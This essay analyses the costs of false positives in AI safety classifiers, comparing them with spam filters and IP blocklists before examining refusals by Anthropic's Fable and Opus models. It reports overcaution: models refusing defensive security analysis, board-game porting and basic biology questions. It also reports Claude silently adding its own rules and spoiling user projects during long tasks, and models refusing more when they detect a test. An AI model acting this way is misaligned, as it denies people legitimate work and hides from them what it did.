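They thought 999 was a reasonable λ for a filter that deletes what it blocks. A filter could instead return the message with an apology and ask the sender to answer a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, and repost it to a private address. The sender then has some extra work but the message isn't lost, so they set λ at 9. If the filter only flags messages and leaves them in the inbox, neither mistake is clearly worse, so λ is 1.

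The researchers tested these settings on 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. The last two columns are calculated from the study's results for its main type of filter.

| What happens to blocked mail | λ | Threshold | Spam caught, out of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 1 | 50% | 396 | 4 |
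| Filter returns it to the sender | 9 | 90% | 373 | 2 |
| Filter deletes it | 999 | 99.9% | 306 | 0 |

The strictest setting wrongly blocked four fewer legitimate messages than the loosest one but let through 90 more spam messages. Both did better than the hand-written keyword rules in Microsoft's Outlook 2000, which caught about 255 spam messages and wrongly blocked about 35 legitimate ones.

The zero in the last row is fragile, because the filter avoided wrong blocks only when it looked for exactly 300 words. At a λ of 999, a single wrong block outweighs all 481 spam messages in the collection and makes the filter worse than no filter. In a companion paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues concluded that the filter wasn't viable if it deleted blocked mail, but was useful with a safety net such as the request to resend. *An Experimental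 Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* tested the same weights on personal email, where the filter did worse than no filter at 999. Personal email is the more realistic test, since messages about linguistics are unusually easy to tell from adverts.

The companion paper adds that a λ of 1 may be acceptable for returned mail "if the recipient does not care about extra work imposed on the sender". This lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%, although the filter is no more accurate and the sender has just as much work to do.

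### The spam folder and the fallback

Sending a legitimate message to a spam folder does less harm than deleting it, because the recipient can still find it. How much less depends on whether they find it in time. A job offer that expires on Friday is lost if the recipient doesn't check the folder until Monday. Suppose deleting a legitimate message does 999 units of harm, and filtering one that the recipient rescues in time does only 1. If people rescue 99% of wrongly blocked messages in time, the average harm is about 11 units, and the threshold for blocking falls from 99.9% to about 92%. If they rescue only half, the average is 500 and the threshold barely moves.

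A spam folder therefore permits more aggressive blocking, as does a fallback to a weaker model. But the spam folder also keeps the full original message and lets the recipient overrule the filter. A biologist whose question goes to Opus gets a different answer and has no way to get the one Fable would have given.

Email providers can let users overrule the spam filter because spam that gets through mostly wastes the time of the person who opens it, although scams and viruses can do more damage. Anthropic couldn't safely offer the same override for dangerous questions, because a poisoner would use it too, and someone else would be hurt.

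Missing a catastrophic request also does more harm than blocking a harmless one, which is the reverse of spam filtering. The early researchers wanted a filter to delete a message only if it was at least 99.9% likely to be spam, whereas an AI company that fears a catastrophe may block a request that is only 0.1% likely to be misuse. The history of spam filtering is therefore a poor argument for allowing most doubtful requests about pathogens. It is a better guide to milder misuse, such as asking a model to write an irritating advert, where one miss does little harm and the company should need strong evidence before refusing.

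Spam is also much more common than catastrophic misuse. It made up about a fifth of the mail in the 1998 test, so even a fairly crude filter could be right about most of what it blocked.

### Blocking the neighbours

A network can use a blocklist to choose which traffic to inspect more closely, in which case a mistake wastes only some computing. During a large attack, it may instead drop all traffic from listed addresses, and a mistake then cuts off a legitimate user. *BLAG*, by Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, studied how accurate blocklists would have to be for this second use.

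Most IP blocklists miss the majority of malicious addresses. Attackers tend to cluster in badly run networks, so one remedy is to widen each entry to cover its neighbours, usually a group of 256 addresses. One study collected 157 public lists and checked them against legitimate visitors to three networks to measure the average share of legitimate addresses that a list would have blocked.

| Network | Blocking only listed addresses | Blocking each whole group of 256 |
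|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14% | 0.66% |
| Second | 0.17% | 6.6% |
| Third | 0.016% | 1.03% |

In the second network, widening the block raised the share of legitimate addresses on an average list from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 15. One list, once widened, would have blocked 67% of the legitimate addresses in one of the networks.

The BLAG system combines many blocklists and widens an entry to cover more addresses only where a sample of past visitors suggests this would block few of the network's own legitimate visitors. In tests, it caught 6.4% to 69.7% of malicious addresses, compared with 0.1% to 18.4% for existing approaches, while letting through 95% to 99.5% of legitimate ones. Wrongly blocking up to 5% of legitimate visitors is still a lot, but during an attack the alternative may be to block everyone.

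An AI company could use the same idea before it blocks a topic. If it sampled past questions about toxins and found that half came from hospitals, it could exempt clinical questions from the start instead of waiting for complaints.

### Many people behind one address

The worst errors come from blocking an IP address that many people share. Internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, using *carrier-grade NAT* equipment. Subscribers usually don't know about it and can't opt out. If one of them sends spam and a website blocks the address, they all lose access to the site.

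Limits on shared addresses can cause trouble even when nobody misbehaves. If a website slows down any address that makes more than 100 requests a minute, a family in Toronto with its own address can make ten without being affected. But if 300 subscribers in Nairobi share an address and make one request each in that minute, the website slows all of them down.

In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed studied how websites treat IP addresses shared by many people. They used data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses, partly by the variety of devices and destinations behind each one. Websites that use Cloudflare limited the request rate of shared addresses three times as often as that of other addresses. Yet on average only 7% of the requests from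 a shared address came from bots, compared with 13.1% for other addresses.

The averages make shared addresses look cleaner than others because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic, which raises that group's average. The median bot share was almost identical, at 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for others, which still gives websites no reason to limit shared addresses three times as often. The researchers think the limits hit shared addresses more because each one combines requests from so many people.

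The limits that Cloudflare's customers set showed this bias, but Cloudflare's own bot detector, which scores each request, did not. So judging individual requests was fairer than judging addresses on the same network with the same users.

Giotsas and Fayed attribute the sharing to a shortage of IPv4 addresses. IPv4, the older and still widely used form of IP address, allows only about 4.3 billion. Registries gave out the largest blocks decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Few addresses were left by the time most people in Africa and South Asia came online, often through mobile networks, so providers there put more customers behind each one. In the Cloudflare data, African networks used shared addresses more than networks elsewhere and had more users on each.

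*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, a second study Fayed worked on, with Habib, Singanamalla and others, complicates this explanation. It examined a day of Cloudflare traffic from February 2025, after removing bots. Worldwide, 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests. In Zimbabwe, 5% sent 83%, and four of the five countries with the most concentrated traffic were in sub-Saharan Africa. But across countries, the number of addresses per person barely correlated with how concentrated the traffic was. Traffic from Syria and Cuba was spread unusually evenly.

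The shortage probably explains why providers began sharing addresses, but each provider's choices determine how widely it shares them. Either way, a student in Harare didn't choose her provider's equipment, and the operators of a website that blocks her address can't easily tell how many other people they have blocked with her.

AI companies face the same problem if they count suspicious requests by IP address. A university with 5,000 students behind one address would produce more false alarms in a day than most individuals do in a year. One solution is the identifier that OpenAI asks its business customers to attach to each user's requests. Companies that use IP addresses to enforce country limits have a different problem, because they need to know where the address is.

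### Inheriting a stranger's record

People can also share an address at different times. When a provider reassigns an address, any blocklist entry for it applies to the new user. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) found that over 60% of the machines it tracked kept one address for two months, but some of the others changed theirs about once a day. A blocklist entry for one of those could apply to the wrong person within a day.

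Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, searched 151 public blocklists for IP addresses that several people used at the same time and for addresses that were reassigned from one user to another. They identified shared addresses by looking for several active users at one address on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. They identified reassigned addresses using records from small measuring devices that volunteers plug into their home networks. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address. A single listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users for as long as 44 days.

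The 60% figure can make the problem look larger than it is, because a list counts towards it even if only one of its many thousands of addresses is shared. Of the 2.2 million listed addresses the researchers saw, they identified about 29,700, or 1.3%, as having several users at once. But they could detect sharing only among people who used BitTorrent, so the true share of such addresses is higher, and 78 is the minimum number of users for that address. The longer of their two observation periods lasted exactly 44 days, so some listings may have lasted longer than that.

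The usual advice to a blocked user is to get a new address. *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), an article by one of the researchers for the regional internet registry APNIC, points out that this may be impossible or too expensive. Changing addresses also doesn't help the next person who gets the old one.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Network operators rarely find out when they block someone by mistake. The person they block can't reach them, and their records show only a refused connection from a listed address, which looks the same whether or not the listing was correct.

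Website blocks have the same weakness. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) describes an Austrian court order that required internet providers to block 11 of the company's addresses. Copyright holders wanted to stop 14 websites, but thousands of others used the same addresses and went offline in Austria for two days. Users saw only that pages wouldn't load, and Cloudflare learned the cause from news reports after its customers had complained.

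Cloudflare has a commercial interest in opposing such orders, and most blocks do much less damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses it matched to websites hosted only one, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. But the typical block is a poor guide to the total damage, because a few addresses can host most of the affected websites. If 99 blocked addresses each host one offending website and the hundredth also hosts 5,000 innocent ones, nearly all the websites that go offline are innocent.

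An AI company can see its own refusals, so it has better information than a network operator, provided it checks a sample of them.

### Verizon's lost mail

Some people who lost email got the blocker to offer them money. *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that on 22 December 2004 the American internet provider Verizon installed new spam filters that refused mail from many large European providers. The filters also affected mail from China and New Zealand. Some European providers asked Verizon to exempt their servers, with only partial success, and people who ran their own mail servers had no chance of getting through.

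Techdirt's *Details Come Out Concerning Lawsuits Over Verizon's Aggressive Email Filtering* (2005) reports that when small businesses said they were losing work because of the filtering, Verizon suggested they use the phone. One man sued in small claims court, and the company told him he could apply for its list of approved senders.

Customers also brought two class actions against Verizon. Their lawyer, Michael Boni, believed that Verizon blocked mail from whole regions because its servers couldn't handle the volume before the 2004 holidays. Verizon denied designing the filters to target any region, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus* (2006). If Boni was right, Verizon chose a broad block because it was quick, much as Anthropic did with biology.

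Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking* gives the terms of a settlement Verizon proposed in 2006. Customers who had missed legitimate mail could claim $3.50 for each month affected, up to $28 for mail from Asia and $21 for mail from Europe. The seven people who brought the cases would get $1,000 each, and their lawyers would get $1.4 million. Verizon also agreed to change its filters to let more legitimate mail through, and both sides said it had already improved them since the lawsuit began.

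The refunds were small for most customers. A lawyer who lost a British client because of a missing email could claim $21, plus any fee for cancelling the service. Customers also had to know that mail had gone missing before they could claim, and many would have learned this only when a sender reached them some other way. If 1% of Verizon's roughly four million internet customers had each claimed $21, the total would have been about $840,000, less than the lawyers' fees. Those legal fees, the publicity and the promise to change the filters probably put more pressure on Verizon than the refunds did.

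The reported terms covered Verizon's customers, who had paid for an email service and not received all their email, but offered nothing to the people whose messages Verizon had refused. MediaPost's *Around the Net* noted that nobody had mentioned compensation for businesses that send commercial email. In the AI case, the nurse who is wrongly refused may be a paying customer who can complain or cancel, but her patient has no contract with the company and probably never learns that a safeguard blocked the nurse's request.

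## Which AI users bear the false positives

A wrong refusal might make one person lose ten seconds and another lose a contract. A count of false positives gives both the same weight, so it can't show who bears the losses from a safeguard's mistakes. The table sorts these losses by kind.

| Cost | Example | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | A programmer rewords a harmless question three times | People whose work uses the same words as attackers |
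| A weaker answer | A virologist's question goes to Opus instead of Fable | Specialists with hard questions |
| Work not done | A security team can't get help reading an attack log | Teams with a deadline and no other model ready |
| Privacy given up | Anthropic stores a law firm's prompts for 30 days | Everyone, but mainly people with confidential material |
| Exclusion | A freelancer can't apply for looser safeguards | People in unserved countries or without an employer to vouch for them |

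Refusal rates don't measure lost privacy or exclusion, because both can happen without a refusal. For example, a freelancer who doesn't qualify for verified access may never send her request.

### Lost time, and refusals that cost money

The usual advice to a blocked user is to reword the question. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* told customers to avoid biology where their application didn't need it, retry blocked requests on an older model, and keep logs to spot patterns in the false positives. A company with software engineers can follow this advice, but by doing so it takes on some of Anthropic's testing.

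Rewording a prompt doesn't help much if the user didn't write the words that caused the block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory. A nurse who asks Fable to shorten a ward handbook might be switched to Opus because one page covers poisoning. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back, and then the handbook may trigger the classifiers again.

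Some refusals also cost users money. If the biology classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still bills for it, and bills separately for the answer from Opus. It gives a credit for the extra cost of resending the conversation. Anthropic charges for these blocks because this makes it more expensive for attackers to test thousands of wordings. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage, because it charges only for blocks in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

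Biology is one of those categories, which is surprising given how much legitimate biology Fable still routes to Opus. The ranking probably relies on Anthropic's narrow definition of a mistake, which excludes blocked virology questions. A virologist can therefore pay for a refusal that Anthropic doesn't count as a mistake. Charging for refusals also weakens a company's incentive to avoid them, because it still earns some money when it refuses.

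### Programmers and security workers

Programmers complained in April 2026 after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, SC Media's summary of reporting by The Register, cites more than 30 complaints that month on Claude Code's GitHub page. Users said the model had refused Russian prompts, material for a cybersecurity lab and work in structural biology. Some said that security exemptions Anthropic had already approved did not work in the API.

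Thirty complaints are weak evidence of how often Opus 4.7 made mistakes. Most people who get a wrong refusal never report it, so thousands more may have been affected. Some who did complain may have been asking for something Anthropic meant to block. The number of complaints can also rise because more people use the product or because one angry post encourages others to complain. Complaints are better evidence of the kinds of mistake that happen. One credible report of an ignored exemption is enough to show that users can be wrongly refused even after passing verification.

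Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, could see errors across many users. Replying in a forum thread called *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor described "a lot of false positives on legit code" and suggested other models. Cursor had a reason to blame Anthropic, since the user had reported the error as a Cursor bug, but its reply fits the other complaints. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user pointed out that rephrasing a blocked request uses more of a customer's paid credits.

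The mistakes could be hard to predict. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate the usage policy and had triggered restrictions on cyber content.

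*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) has the best numbers on false positives in security work. It used 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect computer networks from attack. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about *hardening* (making a system harder to break into) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware.

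These examples are closer to real work than exam questions are, though students in a competition may ask for help differently from a bank's security staff. Most troublingly, models refused more often when users said they were authorized to do the task. The study suggests that models treat this as a sign of an attack. But if students mostly said it when a request already looked dangerous, it may not have caused the refusals. Either way, defenders can't rely on an explanation to get an answer.

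Some developers lost paid work because of a rule unrelated to hacking. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. In late October, Claude Code began refusing the work, citing an instruction against reproducing games. Anthropic's support bot told the owner that the policy had no exceptions. The owner appealed and asked for a way to verify professionals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that the company has since acknowledged the restriction.

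Whether this was a false positive depends on which rights the clients own. Buying a wargame doesn't give anyone the right to copy it, and one commenter argued that only work for the rights holder should count as legitimate. Claude kept doing the work after the rule was reportedly introduced and refused only once the owner had asked it to check whether the rule applied, so someone who hadn't asked might have lost nothing.

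### Scientists

Fable 5's safeguards at first flagged some very simple questions by mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after launch but got a normal answer a day later. Silicon Canals reported the same problem with the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes diseases such as CJD). These cases are consistent with the results of the 120-question test, in which the safeguards blocked every high-school biology question.

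Such mistakes were embarrassing but did little harm when the fallback worked. Scientists whose work Opus couldn't do lost more, but they are harder to find in news reports. A blocked question about protein makes a better story than a failed attempt to design a binding site. Journalists can also test the question in a few seconds, while judging the design attempt takes an expert.

Scientists who build AI models for medicine feared that two restrictions would both affect them. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the policy at launch in a post that began "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," but he didn't document a blocked cancer project. Anthropic meant its limits on AI development for frontier language models, so much of the AI work in a cancer laboratory should have fallen outside them. But a laboratory that trained a large model on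 biological data could reasonably have worried that a classifier would mistake this for frontier language model development.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers call wrong refusals *over-refusal*. They measure it as the share of prompts a model refuses from a set that look dangerous but are harmless, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. This works well for comparing models because they all get the same prompts.

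A model's refusal rate on prompts that researchers chose for being difficult is a poor estimate of how often it refuses real users. Suppose a model refuses 20% of these prompts. If one in 1,000 of a florist's questions resembles them, the florist will be wrongly refused about once in 5,000 questions. If half of a malware analyst's questions do, the analyst will be wrongly refused about once in ten.

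Current models also do too well on the older over-refusal tests for the scores to be very informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them harmless, and sent each one to six models as the first message of a new conversation. The models scored close to perfect on the older over-refusal sets. They may still refuse legitimate work, because the test prompts are single messages without files or a long history, and developers have had years to train on similar ones.

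The same researchers recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models, because no further conversation could change a classifier block. This made sense for a study of whether a model would change its answer. But someone who read only the models' refusal rates would miss the classifier blocks, which caused most of the trouble on Fable 5.

### Language and wording

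People who don't write in English probably have harmless requests refused more often. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared how models handled the same kinds of prompt in English and in Indian languages including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. In all 20 comparisons, models refused harmless prompts more often in the Indian language. In English, they refused only 1.5% to 2.8% of these prompts.

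The direction of the gap is clear, but its size is uncertain because English refusals were so rare that a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. On harmful prompts, only 10 of the 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, and those differences went in both directions. Speakers of these languages were therefore wrongly refused more often, without reliably stronger protection against misuse.

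The study also varied hints about whether the model was being tested. Telling a model explicitly that it was being tested roughly doubled the odds that it would refuse a harmless Hindi prompt. An over-refusal test that looks like a test may therefore overstate how often Hindi speakers have harmless prompts refused. The study found no such effect in English, but models refused so few English prompts that an effect could easily have been missed.

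Counting refusals misses much of the problem in African languages. *TukaBench* (2026) tested harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and models often refused close to half of them. That rate is high partly because the prompts contain words that sound unsafe, so it doesn't show how often models refuse everyday questions. The clearer difference between the languages was that models gave irrelevant or incoherent answers more often in the African languages than in English.

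A farmer who asks in Igbo about storing pesticide safely may get nonsense instead of a refusal, because the model doesn't understand the question. Loosening the safeguards wouldn't fix this, and a company that tracked only refusals would count the question as answered.

Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model refuses within one language. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models *persona prompts*, which ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, and varied how strictly the instructions required an answer. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, with instructions that left them free not to answer, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time, Llama 3 8B 55% and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Wording made little difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

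All of these are old open models, so the percentages don't apply to current products. The results are also weak evidence about how models treat users from particular groups, because asking a model to play a persona is different from telling it who you are. They are better evidence about how false positives vary by task. People who moderate or study hate speech have to show offensive text to a model, and their false positives would be hard to see in an average that included everyday requests about recipes and spreadsheets.

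### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic weakened its answers to people who asked for help with building frontier AI, without telling them. Unlike the other users, they had no chance of noticing that something had gone wrong. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes the methods from the model's system card. Anthropic could change the user's prompt, use *steering vectors* (which shift the numbers a model computes internally), or fine-tune a small part of the model to make it less effective.

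*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Most of those requests would have come from people who build AI models. If these people sent 0.3% of all requests and received every weakened answer, one in ten of their requests would have been affected. The 0.03% also includes requests from the rival developers Anthropic wanted to slow down, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

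Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers found it within hours, and the company soon apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time.

Anthropic defended secrecy on the grounds that hidden safeguards can be narrower, in an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). If users can see every block, an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. An attacker who can't see the block doesn't know which wordings to change, so the developer can leave the harmless requests alone.

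The mechanism is plausible. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, as one would expect if the hidden version had been narrower. But it didn't publish error rates for the two versions, so outsiders can't check how much narrower the hidden version was.

Secrecy is also least effective against its intended targets. A rival laboratory can compare the speed of Fable's code with that of another model's code hundreds of times, and the system card had already described what to look for. A graduate student may have only one attempt and nothing to compare it with, so she is more likely to conclude that her idea was bad.

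Each hidden mistake can also waste much more of a user's time than a visible one. Suppose the hidden safeguard wrongly affects 100 people, and each spends 20 hours looking for a fault that Anthropic introduced, for a total of 2,000 hours. If a visible block wrongly affects 1,000 people but each needs 15 minutes to move to another model, they lose 250 hours. The hidden safeguard is then worse, even though it is narrower and produces 90% fewer false positives.

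Users can't contest a wrong block if they don't know it happened, so Anthropic doesn't get the reports that help it narrow its classifiers. A hidden safeguard could look accurate only because nobody had complained.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, also objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while weakening it for others. His objection still applies to the visible version of the restriction, which exempts Anthropic's own researchers.

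### Suspicion after the apology

The hidden limits made later mistakes look deliberate. In November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude of trying to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. These included its work on *kernels*, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. He said this left the model about as capable as Opus 5.5 at such work.

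Limiting a model's skill during training is a very broad block because it affects everyone who needs that skill, whatever they want it for. Users get no notice, since no classifier has flagged their request. But they don't have to wonder whether a detector has weakened a particular answer.

In another complaint, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Many people would be glad if an AI refused such work openly. Arbus blamed some of the reports on "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. That may well be true, but Pearl notes that Anthropic had deliberately built something similar in June, so a user with a spoiled project cannot tell whether the cause was an accident or a policy.

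### Thirty days of stored prompts

Better detection can reduce wrong refusals, but it may require more information about every user. A company that wants to catch attacks split across many requests has to keep old requests. To look for 50 harmful requests among 10 million, it has to store the other 9,999,950 as well. A topic block doesn't need these records because it can check each request on its own.

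Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. Automated systems scan them for harmful content. Most chat app users probably noticed no difference, since such apps normally save conversations. The rule mattered more to businesses with *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic stores none of their prompts. They had to either give that up to use Fable or stay on an older model.

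So a law firm that had never sent a suspicious request could lose access to the best model because of how Anthropic looked for suspicious requests from others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on abstract puzzles, had the same problem and declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its secret questions would have ended up on Anthropic's computers.

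After complaints from large customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company's promise of "complete privacy", equal to that of zero retention. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the rollout would start in autumn 2026 and that eligible customers could have zero retention until then.

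CX Today's headline overstates the policy. In November, 30-day retention was still the default, and Anthropic described the zero-retention option as temporary and open to withdrawal. Customer-held storage is an improvement for a hospital that can't let an outside company keep patient records for a month. Someone could still steal the stored copy, but the hospital now decides how to protect it. The offer is for organisations, so a therapist with a personal account gets the default 30-day retention.

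The temporary exception also weakens detection, because Anthropic can't search for patterns in requests it hasn't kept. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for a bank with a contract and a known address. But then the loss of privacy falls mostly on users too small to negotiate an exception.

### People who never typed a prompt

Wrong refusals of security work can leave other people's data exposed. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff needed to give a model large volumes of real attack commands to work out what had happened, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) didn't name the developer, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

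Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, so the refusals probably did limited damage. But Hugging Face employs AI specialists and could run GLM on its own hardware. A hospital with two IT staff might have been delayed all weekend, and its patients would have borne the risk without knowing that a safeguard was involved.

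Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online education company Coursera, describes a similar case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of OpenWorker, the team's own open-source AI agent. One tried to hand the job to a weaker model, and the other mapped possible attacks and then stopped. The team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Ng wrote that he couldn't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

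There is a reason to refuse Ng's request, because an attacker could download OpenWorker's public code and send the same one. Ng also promotes open models, so the episode suits his argument. Still, the two refusals gave OpenWorker's users little protection if an attacker could use the same Chinese models that Ng did. Fable 5.1 now allows vulnerability searches in source code, so a request like Ng's may succeed.

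Delayed research could harm patients in the same indirect way, but the harm would be much harder to trace. If a refusal delays a drug designer by two weeks, the drug may reach patients two weeks later, or the delay may be too small to notice in a trial that takes years. No documented case links a late treatment to an AI safeguard.

Refusals also distort the test scores people use to choose models. In one set of results, Vals AI counted each blocked task as a failure, which sharply lowered Fable's science score. A physics laboratory relying on that score may reject a model that would rarely refuse its requests. Artificial Analysis instead counted Opus's answers to blocked tasks as Fable's in its overall index, where about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to Opus. A biology laboratory relying on a score calculated this way may buy a model it can't use. Claude Code made the switches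 to Opus harder to notice by recording them in a separate log instead of in the answer.

### What Anthropic loses

Customers who are wrongly refused can switch to another model, and several of these did for at least part of their work. Schirano built a tool that sends his Claude work to one of two other models, Astra or Neon. Cursor told a paying user of Opus 4.7 to try GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. A security team that has set up a Chinese model for one emergency can easily use it again in the next.

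In July, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that American companies make themselves less competitive by refusing tasks that Chinese models perform. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. One developer's account doesn't show how much business the two companies are losing. Anthropic can count the requests it refuses, but it can't see which ones users then take to a competitor.

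## How developers justify broad or narrow safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology block that it expected to frustrate legitimate users. It gives several reasons for this in its posts, and OpenAI has separately argued for deciding access mainly by who is asking. Most of these reasons hold up for only some of the requests that the companies block.

### One miss could be a catastrophe

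Anthropic justifies its safeguards mainly by the harm that a single successful misuse could do. When it narrowed the biology block in August, it said Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant *uplift*, meaning abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. It cited the US intelligence agencies, which judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

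If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies a lot of blocking. The topic block described earlier stops about 500,000 legitimate questions. If each one costs the user only 10 cents, because a weaker model still answers it, the block costs users $50,000. If the worst outcome is a $1 trillion attack, lowering the chance of that attack by one in 20 million is enough to cover the cost, and nobody can rule out a reduction that small.

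But the same calculation would justify blocking almost any subject with a remote link to weapons, so a developer has to ask how much of the risk comes from each kind of question. Suppose the block lowers the chance of the attack by one in a million, which prevents $1 million of expected harm. If 400,000 of the blocked questions are about schoolwork and everyday health, and they carry 1% of the risk, blocking them prevents $10,000 of expected harm and costs users $40,000. That part of the block isn't worth having, even though the block as a whole is.

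The 1% could rise if attackers began disguising their questions as homework. Still, Anthropic can't have thought everyday questions carried much of the risk, because it let most of them through in August. In June it lacked a classifier that could distinguish these questions from dual-use research well enough.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections for an earlier generation of models, states that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Anthropic aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. That is a sensible way to choose safeguards without such statistics, but it also means the company can't show that its safeguards prevent enough harm to justify their false positives.

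The 2025 report also gives a reason to doubt that one missed request would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four of them did so on all eight. A developer worried mainly about novices can tolerate missing an occasional request, as long as nobody finds a trick that works every time.

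By the time it launched Fable 5, Anthropic was also worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research. An expert who already knows most of the steps may need the answer to only one hard question, and Anthropic had accepted in 2025 that its protection was weaker against people who need only a little guidance. This is a good reason to block some of a virologist's questions, but not a pupil's.

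The evidence on how much the newest model, Mythos 5.2, helps experts is mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

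Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but he complained that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes" and asked what score would have met the threshold. He also doubted that these tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

The threshold doesn't determine what Anthropic blocks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic judged Fable 5 to have met only the lower of two thresholds, CB-1, yet introduced protections aimed at both. Acting before a model is clearly dangerous is reasonable, but it leaves a biologist whose work is blocked with no published test for when or why the block should end. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone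 trying to make a weapon.

### Launching sooner with a broader block

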